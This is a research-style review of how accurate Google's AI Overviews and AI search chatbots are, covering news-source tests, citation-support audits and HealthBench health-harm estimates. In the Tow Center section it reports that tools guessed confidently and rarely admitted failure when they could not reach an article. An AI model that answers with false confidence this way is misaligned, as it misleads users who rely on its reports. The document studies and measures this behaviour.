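Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives this figure as an upper limit, which comes to about 600 million inaccurate answers a day, or 26 million an hour. The Times, in the passage reproduced in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, reports "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". The numbers changed as other outlets repeated them. Digital Today, for example, reports tens of millions a day.

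The result depends heavily on how many searches produce an overview. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of the trending searches they ran. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 62 billion wrong answers a year, just over a quarter of the larger figure.

Both totals are estimates. Trending searches in the United States are not a representative sample of all searches, and Google hasn't published the worldwide share. The 9% figure is even less reliable here, because it comes from trivia questions and the calculation applies it to all searches. Advice on fixing a lawn full of weeds, for example, can be good or bad in several ways, with no single fact to get wrong. SimpleQA also counts each question once, however many people ask it. If overviews are more accurate on common questions, because more good pages cover them, the true total is lower than the calculated one.

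If overviews appeared on 13.7% of real searches and only 1% of them were wrong, there would still be nearly 7 billion wrong answers a year, or about 19 million a day. But that total depends mostly on how many people use Google. A reader looking at one overview needs to know how likely that answer is to be wrong and how much an error would matter.

### Finding the source of a news story

SimpleQA leaves out news because the answers change. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a test with a different kind of known answer, the source of a copied passage. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported the results in Columbia Journalism Review the next month. The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers, copied a passage from each, and asked eight AI search tools for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address,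 making 1,600 queries in all. The tools were ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, DeepSeek and two versions each of Perplexity and Grok.

People marked the replies by hand, so the results don't depend on the accuracy of a checker model. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies, and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more incorrect ones, mainly because they gave definite answers more often. More than half of the replies from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links.

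This 60% should not be compared with Oumi's 9%, because the Tow Center measured whether a tool could name the source of a passage. A tool that fails at this may still answer ordinary questions about the same event correctly. Some of the publishers had also blocked some of the tools from reading their sites. The researchers say that the task may not reflect typical behavior and that they ran each query only once, and they warn against extending the results to all models or news organizations.

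The test used only passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results, so the AI tools were failing at something that a list of links did well. Most of them also guessed when they couldn't reach an article, instead of reporting the failure.

### What journalists found in news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a test closer to ordinary use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from actual audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and were not chosen to trip the assistants up. Journalists rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 without knowing which assistant had written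 each one.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. This figure, which headlines repeat, covers missing context, opinions presented as fact, and poor or absent links as well as false statements. They found significant accuracy problems, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader, in 20% of the answers. That figure includes misquotations. On the question about general factual accuracy alone, they found significant problems in 464 answers, or 17%, and minor ones in another 31%.

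The assistants look quite different depending on which of these measures one uses:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual errors, leaving out misquotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall score but the fewest significant factual errors. Its score was poor because many of its answers had bad links or no direct links. The 76% figure therefore doesn't show that Gemini is usually wrong.

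Several of the errors appeared alongside correct information. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the current pope was Francis and, in the same answer, that he had died on April 21, 2025. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a ChatGPT answer about bird flu, which said that places like Shropshire had set up prevention zones and that poultry there had to stay indoors. Shropshire was in a prevention zone, as was the whole of England, but it had no order to keep birds indoors, an error most people would not notice.

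The type of question made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 14% of answers about where Elon Musk is from, compared with 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war. The first two questions are most like those in SimpleQA, since each has one short answer that doesn't change. This supports Google's point that SimpleQA is unrepresentative, but AI answers seem to be worse on the questions it excludes.

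The study has weaknesses. Broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because they compete with the assistants for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their work. Some ratings were also strict. For example, a Spanish journalist objected that ChatGPT had described the politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience" when the source suggested he lacked "preparation". Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which most people would never type and which may have made good sourcing harder. However, project teams checked each significant issue for evidence, and the finding that assistants gave outdated answers about who was pope hardly depends on how strict the raters were.

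The BBC had run a smaller study in December 2024, so it could compare its own results from the two studies. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The drop in accuracy problems is small enough that it could be due to chance. Some of the improvement may also come from easier questions, because the organizers had to finalize them further in advance the second time, which left fewer of the fast-moving stories that are hardest for assistants.

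None of these figures are for AI Overviews. The EBU considered including AI Overviews but found that Google often didn't show them for current news, including for most of the 30 questions. That is decent evidence that Google was still limiting overviews for news in 2025, at least for searches like these. Gemini also powers AI Overviews, but they are a different product with different links, so Gemini's scores don't apply to them.

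### Newer tests of news answers

In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). All the assistants have changed models since the 2025 tests, so the figures are best read as a record of summer 2025. Other groups have tested newer versions with different questions and had mixed results.

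The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This standard is stricter than Oumi's because a single mistake anywhere in the answer counts, and a long answer has more places where one can occur. Forum AI also said that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, a combined measure with the same problem as the EBU's 45%.

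NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests AI tools with questions based on false stories already in circulation. Ten AI tools repeated the false information 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same year, the share of questions the tools declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If both figures are shares of all questions, the tools repeated falsehoods in about 26% of the answers they gave in 2024 (18 ÷ 69). In that case, roughly half of the rise came from answering questions they would previously have declined.

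A year later the results were better. NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught the false premise. The summaries above search results did less well in some products, and *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) advises more caution with them. A company's search summary may therefore not be as good as its chatbot. The test was also small and covered an unusual situation, since most people don't start from a false story.

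For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, because answers vary from one try to the next. It scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in only one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one chatbot stopped giving an answer that had made sense.

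## Checking each claim against the pages cited for it

A test with one agreed answer per question leaves most of a summary ungraded. Suppose an overview about a concert gives the right date, city and venue but the wrong starting time. Marking the whole answer wrong ignores three correct facts, while marking it right hides a mistake that would make someone miss the show. Grading by sentence has the same problem, because a single sentence can be half true, like the one about Artemis II.

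Researchers split a summary into claims and compare each one with the pages the summary cites. This tests whether the pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true, so researchers can use it on summaries for any search, including one about news from the same day.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two measures are standard:

citation recall = claims that their links fully support ÷ all claims that need checking

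citation precision = links that support their claim ÷ all links

Suppose a summary about an island ferry makes five claims:

| Claim | Links attached to it | What the linked pages say |
|---|---|---|
| The crossing takes 40 minutes. | Timetable | The same |
| The ferry runs every day in summer. | Timetable, tourist board | Both say the same |
| Bicycles travel free. | Tourist board | A bicycle costs £3 |
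| The island has one pub. | None | |
| The first ferry sailed in 1921. | Local history site | The same |

Links support three of the five claims, so recall is 60%. Four of the five links support the claim they are attached to, so precision is 80%. The claim about the pub lowers recall but doesn't affect precision, because it has no link.

Precision and recall are each easy to achieve alone. A system could reach 100% precision by citing one page that clearly supports one claim and leaving every other claim uncited. It could reach high recall by citing every page on the web for every sentence, but its precision would then be close to zero.

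The score also depends on which pages the checker reads. Suppose the local history site mentions the island's only pub. The pub claim still fails under the definition above because it has no link of its own. A more lenient check would accept a claim if any page the summary cites supports it. The pub claim would then pass, and the share of supported claims would be 80%.

### Where the method comes from

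Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined both measures for AI search. They sent 1,450 queries to each of four answer engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat), and 34 trained workers judged the replies. On average, links fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the links supported the sentence that cited them.

They scored whole sentences because there was no clear definition of a single claim, so they had to add a rule for partial support. For example, if two links are cited for "Cycling helps the heart and lowers cholesterol" and each supports a different half, both count as good because together they support the whole sentence.

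Bing Chat had the most precise links and the lowest ratings for usefulness. Liu and colleagues think this is because it often copied text from its sources whether or not the text answered the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, but the example shows that an answer can be very well supported by its sources and still be of little use.

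### Audits since then

Later researchers used language models to do the judging, which let them check far more statements. For *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search and "deep research" systems. Deep research modes search for longer and write a report. More than half of the questions were debate questions, many of them loaded, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

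For each answer, they filled in two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid showed which sources each statement cited, and the other showed which sources supported it. An empty row in the second grid meant that no source supported the statement. Comparing the grids also often revealed links to the wrong page, such as when a statement cited the third source but only the first contained the evidence.

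In the ordinary search modes of You.com and Perplexity, 23% to 47% of statements had no support in any listed source. In the deep research modes, the share ranged from 12.5% with GPT-5 to 97.5% with Perplexity. The 97.5% figure is hard to believe because Perplexity's ordinary search did much better, and the software may have failed to collect all the sources. The checker model's verdicts also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62), so the figures are rough.

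Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. The failure rate is higher when counted by response because a single unsupported statement makes the whole response count as a failure.

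A claim missing from the cited pages may still come from a page the system read. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined this using conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and others the researchers ran themselves. The link directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in anything the researchers could find.

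The claims without any support also scored lowest for factual accuracy. For ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent link supported. Language models gave these ratings, so the scores suggest rather than prove that a missing source is a warning sign in ordinary chatbot conversations. Agnoli and colleagues found no such relationship in health overviews.

A support check can also pass a link that credits the wrong publisher. Columbia Journalism Review found that AI search tools often linked to syndicated or copied versions of news articles. A copy contains the same words as the original, so it supports the same claims.

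### 98,020 claims from AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind on AI Overviews. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, they entered the trending searches from 19 Google Trends categories in a fresh browser with no search history. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews with 61,212 links. Their software downloaded the linked pages, except those on social media and video sites, which often require a login or block automated visitors.

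In the first stage, the language model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split each overview into claims. It had to state one fact per claim, replace pronouns with names, and drop headings and repetitions. A short overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, where American football teams choose new players, became 13 claims. One gave the dates and city, others gave the times of the rounds, and each television channel had its own claim except ESPN, which the model left out.

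In the second stage, the same model compared every claim with the full text of every page the overview cited. This is the lenient kind of check, which passes a claim if any of the cited pages supports it. The model gave each claim one of five labels:

| Label in the study | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it in broader or less exact terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
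| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses it (an unmentioned claim) | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The first two labels count as supported (89.0% of claims) and the other three as unsupported (11.0%). An overview was about 2.6 times as likely to include a claim that the cited pages didn't mention as one they contradicted. There was still roughly one contradicted claim for every three overviews.

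Some claims labeled "vague" could arguably be called unsupported. For example, one overview said the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. on March 15. The cited pages gave that finishing time for the 2025 ceremony and said ceremonies last about three and a half hours. The time is a sensible estimate, but a reader would take it as the published schedule. Counting every vague claim as unsupported would raise the unsupported share to 15.4%.

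More than half of the overviews came from searches about sports or entertainment, and only 74 came from health searches. The 11.0% therefore mostly describes answers about matches, films and celebrities, although rates were broadly similar on most other topics. Many searches appear more than once because they trended on several days, but counting each distinct search equally barely changed the result, with support at 89.1%.

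### How people checked the software

Two annotators compared 100 of the overviews with the claims the model had extracted from them. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, usually because they made no sense without context, and none misstated the overview. But the model had missed 273 facts, or about one in six, and nobody knows how many of those the cited pages supported. If the model tended to skip complicated sentences, where mistakes may be more common, the 11.0% figure is too low.

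People also checked 100 verdicts from the second stage, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98, including all 60 that put a claim on the unsupported side. This agreement is much higher than in most studies that use a checker model, but 20 verdicts per label is a small sample. Even when people agree with all 20, the true error rate for that label could be as high as about 14%.

The software overstated the support in both disagreements, one on a "clear" claim and one on a "vague" claim. If the first claim should have been labeled "vague", the total doesn't change. If it should have had one of the unsupported labels, the mistake matters more than it seems, because there are so many "clear" claims. An error rate of one in 20 among them would add about four percentage points to the 11.0%.

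### Weather forecasts and missing videos

Some of the 11.0% comes from how the researchers collected their data. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims had support, far less than in any other category. Many of these searches were for the day's weather or pollen count, which the overview took from Google's live data feeds. By the time the software downloaded the cited weather page, often hours or days later, its figures had changed. The checker model correctly identified a mismatch, but the overview may have been right when it appeared.

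Searches about school closures had the same problem, because districts update their pages by the minute during a storm. Removing 12 such overviews raised support in the jobs and education category from 76.9% to 87.7%. After similar corrections in technology and shopping, support in 18 of the 19 categories was between 85.9% and 94.8%.

The weather problem has little effect on the overall figure because climate searches produced only 128 of the 7,583 overviews. If these were of average length, excluding them would lower the unsupported share from 11.0% to about 10.3%.

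The missing social media pages could make a larger difference. An overview might take a fact from a YouTube video that the software never opened, and the claim would then look unsupported. Xu and colleagues counted the contradicted and unmentioned claims in overviews that cited at least one such page, and found 5,658. If the unopened pages supported every one of them, the unsupported share would fall to:

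(10,816 − 5,658) ÷ 98,020 = 5.3%

This is a lower limit rather than a best estimate. An overview with one link to Facebook and seven to newspapers probably didn't take all its unsupported claims from Facebook.

The limit also seems too low by the study's own definitions. A claim that one cited page contradicts and another supports should be labelled "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported. Opening the videos could therefore move unmentioned claims into the supported group, but not contradicted ones. About 4,230 of the 5,658 were unmentioned, and subtracting only those leaves 6.7%. The true share for these searches is probably between 6.7% and 11.0%, unless the software passed too many claims.

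### Unsupported claims come in clusters

An average of 11.0% could mean that nearly every overview has one or two unsupported claims, or that some have many and others have none. A simple calculation helps to tell these apart. If every claim had the same 89% chance of support, independently of the rest, an overview with 12.9 claims, the average number, would be fully supported with a probability of:

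0.89^12.9 ≈ 0.22

The cited pages would then support every claim in about 22% of overviews. The actual figure was 41.9%, or 3,141 of the 7,491 overviews that the researchers could check. The other 4,350 averaged about 2.5 unsupported claims each.

Part of the gap comes from differences in length. Overviews had 0 to 64 claims, and short ones are more likely to be free of problems. If errors were independent, 32% of overviews would be fully supported, rather than 22%, if half had five claims and half had 21. That is still well below 41.9%, so errors probably do cluster in some overviews, though an exact test would need the number of claims in every overview.

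At the other extreme, 205 overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims, and 64 had support for none. Weather searches probably account for some of these. In others, the model may have gotten the subject wrong or used a source it didn't cite, either of which would affect many claims at once.

Because unsupported claims cluster, a reader who finds one has reason to distrust the rest of that answer. Google could also remove a large share of these claims by withholding the worst overviews, without making every answer shorter or more cautious. To do this, its systems would have to recognize those overviews in advance.

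The share of fully supported overviews is close to the 39% that Oumi classed as both right and fully supported in its test with trivia questions. The match may be a coincidence, because Oumi used different questions, a different checker model and only the linked passages. Statements in health answers were supported much less often. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements linked to them, though their study used longer questions and different checking software.

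### Are the cited sites better than ordinary results?

Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 with a published measure that combines several expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.00, The New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. Links in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for links on the first page of results for the same searches. Overviews had the higher average in all 19 categories, although the difference could be due to chance in three small ones. About 40% of the overview links and half of the first-page links had no score.

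Much of this advantage seems to come from linking less often to social media and video sites. Posts by ordinary users made up 14.2% of the links in overviews and 41.4% of those on the first page of results. The researchers also repeated the comparison with only the sites covered by a second rating system, trying three such systems in turn. With two of the three, the gap on their original measure shrank to less than 0.01. So the news sites that overviews link to are probably not much better than those in ordinary search results.

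*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found the opposite using categories from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets. The type of rating can't fully explain the difference, because overviews still scored higher when Xu and colleagues applied that site's factuality ratings to their own data. The earlier study's fixed set of questions and older overviews may matter more.

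The comparison also depends on which ordinary results are included. Agnoli and colleagues compared health overviews with the top five results, excluding videos, and checked the pages themselves for things like a qualified author and a disclosure of funding. Ordinary results did slightly better on four of the six criteria, and overviews did better on none. The top five is arguably the fairer comparison, since few people read to the bottom of the page. But the study covers only health, where Google has long ranked official and academic sites highly.

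In the study of trending searches, only 25.0% of the sites an overview cited were among the first five results. The cited links from outside the first page of results had slightly higher credibility scores than the others.

Chat assistants with web search also draw mostly on reputable sites. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested several of them on topics prone to misinformation. Between 71.4% and 86.3% of the sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get into AI answers.

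### Why good sources don't guarantee support

Xu and colleagues found a weak connection between credible sources and supported claims. This is not very surprising, because choosing credible pages is a separate step from rewriting them faithfully.

There is some sign that topics with more credible sources also have more of their claims supported. Science had the most credible sources, averaging 0.77, and 91.8% of its claims were supported. Shopping averaged 0.62, with 85.9% of claims supported even after the correction for live data. But the subject may explain both figures. A scientific discovery usually has several careful articles about it, while a trending product may have only a shop's page and some videos. Sports had more credible sources than health but a smaller share of supported claims.

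Better sources still help, because a faithful summary of a reliable page is more likely to be true than a faithful summary of a joke. But they can't prevent every unsupported claim, and the researchers doubt that anything can with current technology.

### Between Google and its critics

Xu and colleagues conclude that AI Overviews do better than critics often claim but worse than Google suggests. They credit Google with citing credible sites and with a high rate of supported claims on health, politics and science, where mistakes can do the most damage. But nearly one claim in nine lacked support in the cited pages, and more than half of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

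The criticism of Google holds up well. Even by the most favorable calculation, one claim in 19 is unsupported, which doesn't fit Google's promise to show only information that top web results back up.

The defense against the critics is weaker. As evidence that other AI search tools do much worse, the paper says that 50% to 90% of statements in an earlier test lacked full support. That range, from Wu and colleagues, is for whole responses. Comparing like with like gives a mixed result:

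| | Unsupported claims or statements | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, trending searches | 11.0% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o with web search, medical questions | About 30% | Nearly half |

AI Overviews score better when measured by claim and slightly worse when measured by answer, so either side could pick a figure to suit its case. The questions, checkers and answer lengths also differ, so the table can't show which product is more faithful to its sources.

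The study also leaves out much of what health charities object to. When extracting claims, the model was instructed to omit "advice, instructions, recommendations to the reader", because a recommendation is not a fact that can be checked against a page. If an overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the software would probably have removed that line before checking anything. Missing warnings don't lower the score either. The 94.8% support rate for health therefore covers only the factual statements in 74 overviews on trending topics, not the safety of their advice.

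## How often health summaries contain harmful claims

An error rate counts the wrong year for a film and the wrong dose of a heart drug equally, but a harm rate has to separate them. Agnoli and colleagues came closest to measuring a harm rate for AI Overviews. In September 2026 they collected overviews for thousands of health questions and graded them against physicians' lists of good and bad content. Where the physicians had named a specific error to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained at least one, though this doesn't mean that 22% of health overviews are harmful.

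### What a harm rate needs

Experts first have to say which statements would be dangerous. If a drug can become toxic within days, checking a patient's blood every two weeks could catch the problem too late, but most people would see nothing wrong with that advice.

Harm rates should also account for severity, so that a rash doesn't count the same as a death. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists used the World Health Organization's definitions of harm to rate 4,249 possible actions, considering both the harm of recommending a bad action and the harm of leaving out a necessary one. Depending on the AI system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%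 of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice. The test didn't include AI Overviews, and doctors' questions differ from patients', so these rates don't apply to search summaries.

A harm rate should make clear which answers it covers. Scimex's *Don't ditch your human GP for Dr Chatbot quite yet* reports that experts thought 22% of a search chatbot's answers about medicines could lead to death or severe harm, but they had rated only 20 answers. The chatbot was Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers had asked it about 50 common drugs, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines* (2024). If the researchers picked the 20 answers because they looked doubtful, the share among all the answers would be much lower.

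These are all rates of potential harm. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the research, found little direct evidence of how often wrong AI advice delays treatment or causes complications or deaths.

### How HealthBench works

Agnoli and colleagues took their questions and grading rules from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well language models handle health conversations. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, one gives seven points for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another deducts eight points for recommending a double dose of warfarin.

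The score for an answer is:

points for every criterion met, including negative ones ÷ all the positive points available

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their test of a medical assistant that their company makes. A clinician asks about a patient with hemophilia who has a bleeding joint and falling blood pressure. The example lists four criteria:

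- Tell the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two (+10).
- Fail to direct the clinician to emergency help (−10).
- Mention giving fluids (+7).
- Recommend a specific dose of clotting factor (+8).

The assistant mentioned fluids but did none of the other things it should have. It scored 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, or −12%, which would become zero under HealthBench's rules.

The example also shows that a negative criterion can describe an omission, so a count of penalties can include omissions as well as false statements.

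In this system, points for good content can offset penalties for dangerous content. An answer that earned 40 of 50 positive points but lost 8 for recommending the double dose of warfarin would still score 64% (32 ÷ 50). The overall score is therefore a poor guide to safety, so Agnoli and colleagues report harmful content separately.

The physicians' lists are also open to dispute. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, criticizes HealthBench for using criteria that were weighted by hand and not tied to graded medical evidence. Physicians also often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases, each judged by two to five physicians, and found disagreement in 22.5% of them. Few of these disagreements arose because some physicians were generally stricter than others. Disagreement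 was more likely when the question was ambiguous or lacked information, which is also common in searches.

### What the overviews scored

Agnoli and colleagues kept the 3,611 HealthBench questions that were in English and concerned a health problem. They entered each one into Google over three days in September 2026, using settings for a user in the United States. Nearly all the questions produced an overview, and 3,474 overviews had enough text to grade. HealthBench's grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then judged each overview against each of its criteria separately, making 41,180 judgments in total.

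The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They lost points for omissions as well as errors, so the other 61.8% is not the share of their content that was wrong. They earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for omissions and 11% were for errors they stated.

These scores partly reflect HealthBench's design as a standard for chatbots. The overviews averaged 283 words, and HealthBench is meant for somewhat longer answers. It also rewards a model for asking about missing details, whereas an overview has to answer straight away. Scores on accuracy and completeness were lowest, averaging 19.5%, for questions where the right advice depends on the country. Setting every search to the United States may have contributed.

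But *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* found the same pattern when Copilot and Gemini answered patients' questions about cancer drugs taken by mouth. Their answers were highly accurate but only moderately complete. Missing content is therefore probably a real weakness of AI health answers, even if the 21.6% figure exaggerates the problem for overviews. This finding also fits the British charities' complaint that summaries leave out the conditions on which advice depends.

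### 22% or 13%

The physicians had written at least one penalty for inaccurate content for 2,065 of the 3,474 overviews. About 459 of those overviews contained something on the list:

459 ÷ 2,065 = 22.2%

459 ÷ 3,474 = 13.2%

Both percentages count the same harmful overviews. The 22.2% covers only questions for which a physician had thought of a particular mistake. Physicians presumably did so more often where a mistake was likely, so the figure is probably too high for the whole set. The 13.2% is calculated as if the other 1,409 overviews contained no harmful claims, although nobody had listed any to look for in them.

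Both figures also include errors that are unlikely to hurt anyone. Agnoli and colleagues call the category "inaccurate or potentially harmful" and count an overview if it receives any accuracy penalty, from a small one to the full ten points. A count of severe errors alone would be lower, possibly much lower.

The rate also varied a lot with the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Overviews with a listed error to avoid | Share that contained one |
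|---|---|---|
| How much detail to give | 161 | 35.4% |
| Uncertain evidence or diagnosis | 625 | 27.5% |
| Matching the reader's expertise | 333 | 23.7% |
| Advice that depends on the country | 410 | 18.3% |
| Health records and data | 55 | 16.4% |
| Missing details | 335 | 14.3% |
| Possible emergencies | 146 | 13.0% |

The total would have been higher if HealthBench had included more questions about uncertain evidence, and lower if it had included more about emergencies. Nobody has shown that its mix of questions matches what people ask Google.

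The questions are also unusually long, and many were whole conversations joined into a single search. Agnoli and colleagues repeated their main analyses on 1,714 single-message questions of 44 words or fewer. The average score for accuracy and completeness was almost the same (39.6% compared with 39.3%), which suggests that the longest questions didn't cause the low scores. However, the check didn't include a separate rate of harmful content, and 44 words is still long for a search.

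According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), physicians found 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients' questions unsafe. The top of that range is close to the 13.2% figure, but the products, questions and definitions all differ. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* gives a more extreme example of how much results depend on the test. One analysis of cancer studies put the hallucination rate at about 23%, while a test designed to provoke errors found 50% to 82%. According to the paper, neither figure is the rate in ordinary use.

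To estimate how often harmful claims appear in everyday health searches, researchers would need a random sample of real searches, with repeated searches counted each time, and clinicians to grade the severity of each error. Outsiders without Google's records would need a substitute, such as search histories shared by a panel of volunteers.

### Passing a general check

Two other results from the same study look much better for Google. HealthBench's general criterion that an answer should contain no factually incorrect information applied to 861 of the overviews, and 93.4% of those met it. On 413 questions about possible emergencies, 94.9% of the overviews referred the reader to care with appropriate urgency.

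The general check misses many errors. Among overviews that passed it and had a physician-listed error to avoid, 28% contained one of those errors. GPT-4.1 made both judgments, but the general check requires enough medical knowledge to spot a mistake unaided, while a specific criterion describes the mistake to look for. A low error rate from a general check may therefore mean only that the checker failed to recognize the errors.

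Some of the 28% may also be disputable criteria rather than missed errors. A physician may have listed a statement as an error when other physicians would accept it, and GPT-4.1 may have been right to accept it the first time.

The result on emergencies is more reassuring, because the most important advice in an emergency is to get urgent care. About 21 of the 413 overviews failed. HealthBench tests for unnecessary alarm as well as missed emergencies, so some of the 21 may have told people to go to a hospital when they didn't need to. The others could be very serious for the people involved, and an average score doesn't show how serious.

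### Correcting for a strict checker

Agnoli and colleagues also measured support, using a small checker model called HallOumi to compare statements in the overviews with the pages linked to them. HallOumi judged 47.1% of 12,175 statements to be supported. To find out how far to trust that figure, two people judged 100 statements by hand, 60 by one and 40 by the other:

| | People said supported | People said not supported |
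|---|---|---|
| HallOumi said supported | 51 | 3 |
| HallOumi said not supported | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 67 | 33 |

HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 supported statements (76.1% sensitivity) and rejected 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (90.9% specificity). Most of its mistakes came from rejecting supported statements, so its 47.1% figure for support is too low.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. The positive results include most of the people who have it and a few who don't. Here, if the true share of supported statements is *p*, HallOumi should accept:

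0.761 × *p* + 0.091 × (1 − *p*)

The first part is the supported statements it correctly accepts, and the second is the 9.1% of unsupported statements that it lets through. Setting this equal to 0.471 and solving for *p* gives the correction formula:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670 = 56.7%

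Out of 1,000 statements, 567 would then be supported. HallOumi would accept about 432 of those and 39 of the other 433, for a total of 471, which matches the number observed.

The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because it relies on only 100 hand-checked statements. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45.3% to 68.6%. The formula also assumes that HallOumi makes mistakes at the same rate in all the overviews as it did in the sample. Only one person checked each statement, so the sample can't show how often people would have disagreed.

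The 22.2% figure for harmful content has no such correction. Agnoli and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on 3,000 examples and found that it agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other. But those examples cover only the 34 general criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. About 85% of the criteria in the study, including the listed errors, were specific to one question.

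Small grading mistakes could change this rate considerably. Suppose GPT-4.1 checked each overview for three errors and wrongly reported each one 3% of the time. It would then flag about 9% of the overviews that contained none (1 − 0.97³). If it also caught every real error, correcting for the false flags would lower the 22.2% to about 15%. If it missed some real errors, the true rate would be higher. Physicians could measure how often GPT-4.1 was wrong by rechecking a few hundred of the flagged and unflagged overviews.

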